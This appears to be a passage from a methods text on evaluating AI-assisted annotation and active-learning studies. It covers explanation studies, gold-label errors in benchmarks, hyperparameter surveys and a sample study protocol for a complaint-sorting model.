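Results from the proxy task wrongly predicted which explanation people would prefer in use, and did not show that similar meals helped people notice the AI's mistakes. People's preferences in the actual task were also misleading, because most favoured the ingredient lists, which left them more likely to accept bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

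They suggest that people have to study the explanations to predict the AI's answer, but can ignore them when only judging a meal. Asking people to think aloud may also change how they work. When 11 people did the actual task while talking through their reasoning, eight preferred similar meals as explanations, as in the proxy task. Most of them were graduate students, so the difference might come from who took part.

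The actual task also shows why a study needs several baselines. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its advice alone and 74% with explanations as well. Explanations seem to have helped, but only to about the 75% that someone would have scored by accepting every recommendation without looking at the food. The comparison between 68% and 74% also appears to treat the 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from only 84 people. One person's answers tend to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.02 suggests.

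### Errors in the gold labels

The measured accuracy of a model and its annotators depends on the labels that researchers treat as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets and had five people review each flagged example they checked. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of quick drawings. The true figures could be higher, because nobody reviewed the labels that the algorithm had not flagged.

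Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in about 6% of the 50,000 validation labels in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) later put the figure at 11.1%, using a relabelling of every image by people. Another relabelling gave 15.7%, and the two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images, so corrected labels are not certain either.

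Gold-label errors are especially common among the examples that look hardest. Guo tested 66 classifiers on the photos, and for 1,892 photos, every classifier's answer differed from the gold label. Of those that the relabelling could settle, 61% had a wrong gold label. Uncertainty sampling would not select exactly the same photos, since a classifier can be confident in an answer that differs from the gold label. But researchers who evaluate annotators on hard examples still need to check the gold labels for those examples, not only the average error rate.

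Suppose 5% of the gold labels for the kettle and toaster complaints are wrong. A clerk who makes no mistakes would score 95%, while one who makes the same mistakes as the person who made the gold labels would score 100%. If 20% of the gold labels are wrong among the complaints the sorter asks about, the perfect clerk would seem to get one query in five wrong. The nine of ten annotators who labelled the currency story "Business" may have received lower scores for this reason.

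Wrong gold labels also affect simulations. A simulated annotator that returns them makes mistakes that nobody has recorded, and a learner that queries hard examples may receive many of these wrong labels.

Correcting the errors in some datasets greatly changes models' scores. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the examples checked from two collections that test whether models can translate sentences into formal logic. Leading language models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher after the corrections. Smaller error rates may not affect how models rank. Northcutt and colleagues found that corrections did not change the ranking on ImageNet, but calculated that a smaller model would overtake a larger one if mislabelled examples became 6% more common.

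Errors can also spread from one dataset to the next. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced some wrong answers to older datasets that developers had reused without checking. They looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the official answer. GPT-5.4 then combined the judgements of several strong models and rated 95% of the 200 most suspicious official answers as wrong. Since language models share mistakes, some of the answers rated wrong may have been right.

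Researchers also have to choose which labels to recheck. If they review only the examples where their own model disagrees with the label, corrections can only raise its score. A random sample, reviewed by people who can't see the model's answers, avoids this bias.

### Gains that depend on the set-up

Studies with gold labels have often produced conflicting results about whether active learning works. To find out why, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) ran 4.6 million simulations in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*. They combined 92 datasets, 28 implementations of selection rules, six batch sizes and three types of classifier, with 100 starting points per dataset.

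Only rules based on the margin between the top two classes beat random selection overall. On most datasets, the rules differed by less than one percentage point, and no rule did well on all of them. Two software versions of one method, QUIRE, were meant to be the same, but their results had a correlation of only 0.445.

Gonsior and colleagues then drew smaller samples of these experiments to see how many they needed to reproduce the overall ranking. With fewer than about 2,000, the ranking often changed from one sample to the next. With about 4,000 or more, it almost always agreed closely with the full results. Many earlier comparisons used fewer than that, or varied only one or two settings, which could explain why they contradict each other.

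Of the 306 papers Kath and colleagues reviewed, 65 did not compare their method with random selection. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) calls this a critical flaw, because active learning sometimes does no better. It also recommends publishing the learning curves of both methods, so that others can calculate whichever summary they prefer.

Live studies are impractical for detecting small differences in accuracy. If the final accuracy of the models people train has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a one-point advantage takes 394 people per group. Simulations are therefore better for choosing between similar selection rules, and researchers can save live studies for larger effects that only appear with real people, such as anchoring.

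### A protocol for the complaint sorter

Suppose the company wants to know whether clerks train a better sorter when they can see its predictions. A sound study could run as follows:

1. **Prepare the complaints.** Use 5,000 old complaints whose repair records show which product the customer sent in. Have two engineers check a random sample of the records without seeing any predictions. Keep 1,000 random complaints for testing, and report results with and without any that remain in dispute.
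2. **Choose the learner by simulation.** Try several selection rules, batch sizes, starting sets and patterns of clerk error on other complaints. Fix the software before the study starts.
3. **Set the main measure and the group size.** Measure the sorter's accuracy on the test complaints after each clerk has worked for two hours, so that slow questions count as a cost. To detect half a standard deviation, recruit 128 people who do this kind of work and show predictions to a random half.
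4. **Include random selection.** In each half, let the sorter choose the questions for 32 people and choose them at random for the other 32. The same 128 people can then also show whether choosing questions helps. Testing whether predictions do more harm when the sorter chooses the questions takes about 500 people, if that difference in harm is half a standard deviation.
5. **Give everyone some of the same complaints.** Have each clerk label 40 complaints before training and another 40 afterwards, without predictions. Swap the two sets for half of the clerks, and do not train on the answers. This allows a fair comparison of the clerks and shows whether their own judgement has changed.
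6. **Record the whole exchange.** Save every question, prediction, answer and response time, and include a "don't know" button. Spread the work over several days so that trust has time to change. At the end, ask the clerks to predict the sorter's answers to new complaints, and ask separately about trust and satisfaction. Leave thinking aloud to a separate group.
7. **Find out where accuracy was lost.** Retrain each sorter on the same questions with correct labels, much as the Malmö researchers reran their volunteers' image sequences. Then run the learner again from the start with correct answers, letting it choose new questions. If the three versions score 84%, 88% and 91%, wrong labels cost four points directly, and poorly chosen questions cost another three.
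8. **Analyse one result per clerk.** Each clerk trains one sorter, so 128 clerks provide 128 results, however many labels they give. Report the difference between the groups with its margin of error, include everyone who started, and publish the learning curves and anonymised records.
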